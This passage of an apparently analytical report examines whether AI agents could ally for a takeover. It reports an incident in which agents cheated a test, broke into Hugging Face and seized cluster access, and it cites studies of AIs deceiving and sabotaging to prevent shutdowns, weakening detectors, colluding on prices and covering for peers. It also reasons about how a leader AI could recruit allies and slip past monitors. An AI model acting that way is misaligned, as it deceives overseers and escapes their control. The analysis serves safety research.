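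This kind of partial refusal could be worse for a leader than a plain one. The leader can replace an ally that declines at the start, but an ally that objects to a particular step may do so when the plan already depends on its help.

### Could the agents trust one another?

The agents soon developed rules for working together. They marked tasks with an owner, asked others to hold off, and vetoed one another's proposals. When one agent stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over its work. The first agent later returned, thanked the teammate and left it in charge.

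The rules often failed too. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Others ignored requests to pause, or overwrote shared work that a colleague had asked them to leave alone. Some of this looks like ordinary confusion in a large group that had formed a few days earlier. It still makes a long secret plan harder to carry out, because a careless partner can damage the plan as much as a disloyal one.

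Agents also couldn't be sure who had sent a message, because anybody could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent worried that messages might come from a malicious agent. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

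A signature would help a leader and an ally because each could be sure that an offer came from the other. But it would give the ally no more reason to think that the leader will keep its promise after a takeover.

### No agent told a human

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to tell a human about the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. It found three to six that considered it and none that tried.

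How much this should reassure a leader depends on whether the agents decided independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting a human, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. No agent did, so if they were independent, the risk from each was probably below 0.25%, far less than the 10% to 70% in the earlier examples. But nearly all of them were copies of one model in almost the same situation. If they were all bound to choose alike, their silence counts as only one choice, and it would be unsurprising even if the chance of a report had been 50%.

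The agents that considered reporting also had no easy way to do so. Some thought it wasn't their task, and some saw no user or other person to contact, though they didn't look for one. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. An AI monitor differs because its developer has asked it to report problems and given it a way to do so.

OpenAI has some evidence that this difference matters. It normally uses AI monitors to read its models' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for this test. When it later ran them on the records, they were very effective at flagging the incident. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It ran this check in hindsight, and the agents weren't trying to win the monitors over. Still, the result suggests that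 an AI whose job is to report may do so even when the AIs taking part would not.

People learned of the attack without any agent's help. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. It could have acted earlier. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the sighting's significance. People could also fail to act if an AI reported a leading AI's plan.

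The investigation depended on an AI's honesty. There was too much material for the investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out. They could check the cases of possible reporting that Sol found, but they couldn't easily find any it had missed.

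### Would an AI protect another AI that it was checking?

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested a situation closer to the one a monitor faces. One AI graded another's work, and if the grade was too low, the second AI would be shut down. Nobody told the grader to protect the other AI or rewarded it for doing so. SSON's *Where Control Breaks in Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports that all seven models tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, tried to prevent the shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the models used deception and sabotage, and that the researchers call this behaviour "peer preservation".

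If an AI monitor protected other AIs without being asked, the leading AI would get the monitor's silence without offering anything in return. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) warns that AI monitors might cover for one another in this way.

The same page suggests a possible cause that is less helpful to a leading AI seeking allies. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and the models may treat the deletion of a working AI as a harm. If so, they should treat a plan to take power from humanity as a much greater harm. A monitor that inflates a grade to save a harmless AI from deletion might still report a dangerous one.

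A team from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford ran another shutdown experiment. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a news report that draws on the German newspaper Bild, says that agents had to oversee another system and switch it off if necessary, and that they tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One agent compared switching off the other system to murder if its memory or identity would be lost. The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) instead describes agents sabotaging their own shutdown, which would not show loyalty to other agents.

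If the figure does describe loyalty to a partner, it is high enough to worry a developer but too low for a leader to rely on. Suppose each of the five monitors in the earlier example independently had a 38.3% chance of covering for the leader. The leader would escape less than 1% of the time if one report was enough to raise the alarm, and 29% of the time if it took three. Interfering with a shutdown is a different act from hiding evidence of a plot, so the real rates could be much higher or lower.

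*SurvAIval* (2026), a study of how AI agents try to preserve themselves, found much less sign of loyalty between AIs. In one test, an agent labelled transcripts for training a deception detector, so mislabelling them would weaken the detector. The agent mislabelled 21% of the deceptive transcripts when the detector was going to monitor the agent itself, compared with 7% when it was going to monitor another agent or a human employee.

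A leader could still use this self-interest. Even a potential ally that didn't care what happened to the leader would have its own reason to weaken a detector that would watch them both, though not one that would watch only the leader.

Another result from *SurvAIval* is a reason for caution in interpreting the shutdown experiments. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of cases when it would remove them, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary software tool. Agents that protected the tool never mentioned their own survival. Some of what looks like solidarity among AIs may therefore be a general reluctance to lose something useful.

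Developers may not want their models to report misconduct too freely. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists "coaching whistleblowers" among four kinds of misbehaviour observed in leading models. A company has good reasons to discourage this, since an AI may misunderstand what it sees and accuse an innocent person. But an AI that learns to stay out of whistleblowing could also fail to report another AI, unless its developer gives it a clear channel to do so.

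### When their jobs conflict

In the Hugging Face incident, helping the group rarely conflicted with an agent's own aims until late in its run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) looks at what happens when agents have incompatible goals. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars", get stuck in "conflict loops"* (2026) describes the experiment, in which several agents shared a computer system and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first none of them knew about the others.

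The agents were fighting within four hours of noticing one another. Each concluded that the others were interfering on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of accounts and wrote software to keep attacking their rivals automatically. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 disguised one of its attacks as routine maintenance. A copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off its rivals' access and recognised that this might harm "real colleagues", but thought an endless conflict could be worse.

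The experiment is evidence against automatic loyalty among AIs. The agents came from one developer and disagreed only about how to rewrite a program, yet they put their own instructions first. A leader and an ally that wanted different futures would disagree about far more. But the agents began without any agreement, and each misread the others' intentions. A leader could explain its plan and offer terms before a conflict started.

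Some of the agents did make peace. They apologised, removed their hostile software and arranged a truce. They also explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 confessed that it had behaved badly while its peers had acted with integrity.

Some of the agents in conflict asked a person to settle it, whereas the agents in July, which were useful to one another, told no one. The situations differed in other ways, and in Anthropic's experiment the agents could easily leave a note where people would find it. But if the pattern is general, an alliance is most likely to be exposed when its members come into conflict. A leader that tried to cheat an ally before the takeover would then risk being exposed as well as losing the ally's help.

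Anthropic also tested agents that could gain from cooperating, by having them compete to sell goods for profit. When they could talk privately, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they still matched one another's prices exactly by watching the public listings. Unlike the simple pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, these agents are general models of the kind developers also use as monitors, so monitors might also coordinate without private messages.

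The price experiment and the fights over the shared program suggest that today's agents cooperate readily when it helps with their current task and attack one another when it doesn't. An alliance to take power would involve both situations, since the partners would share an interest in winning but compete over the gains.

### How close was this to a takeover attempt?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, found it much more alarming than she had expected. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and perhaps left one another occasional notes. In a personal post, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the simpler kinds of cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The investigation itself did not make this judgement.

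Cotra's reasons are the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how far they went to mislead the scorer. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but she believes they could easily have hidden.

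The main weakness of this comparison is that it measures how the agents behaved more than what they wanted. They were trying to pass a test, and most showed no interest in controlling anything once it was over. An agent that wants a better score has little reason to hide for months. Agents trained on longer and more open-ended work might develop longer-term goals, but the incident doesn't show that they have.

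The group also depended on computers it didn't control. Early on 12 July, many of its members stopped running at the same moment, including all of the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an unexpected outside process probably stopped them, but they don't know why. Activity fell sharply but didn't end. Other agents later rediscovered the message board, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

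In Cotra's account of what could follow, a hidden group of today's agents might recruit each new, more capable model as the company builds it, and try to make sure that the model shares the group's interests. The most capable AI would then join an alliance that weaker systems had started, instead of starting one itself. It would find compute, useful positions and friendly monitors already in place, but would have to decide whether it still needed the AIs that had arranged them.
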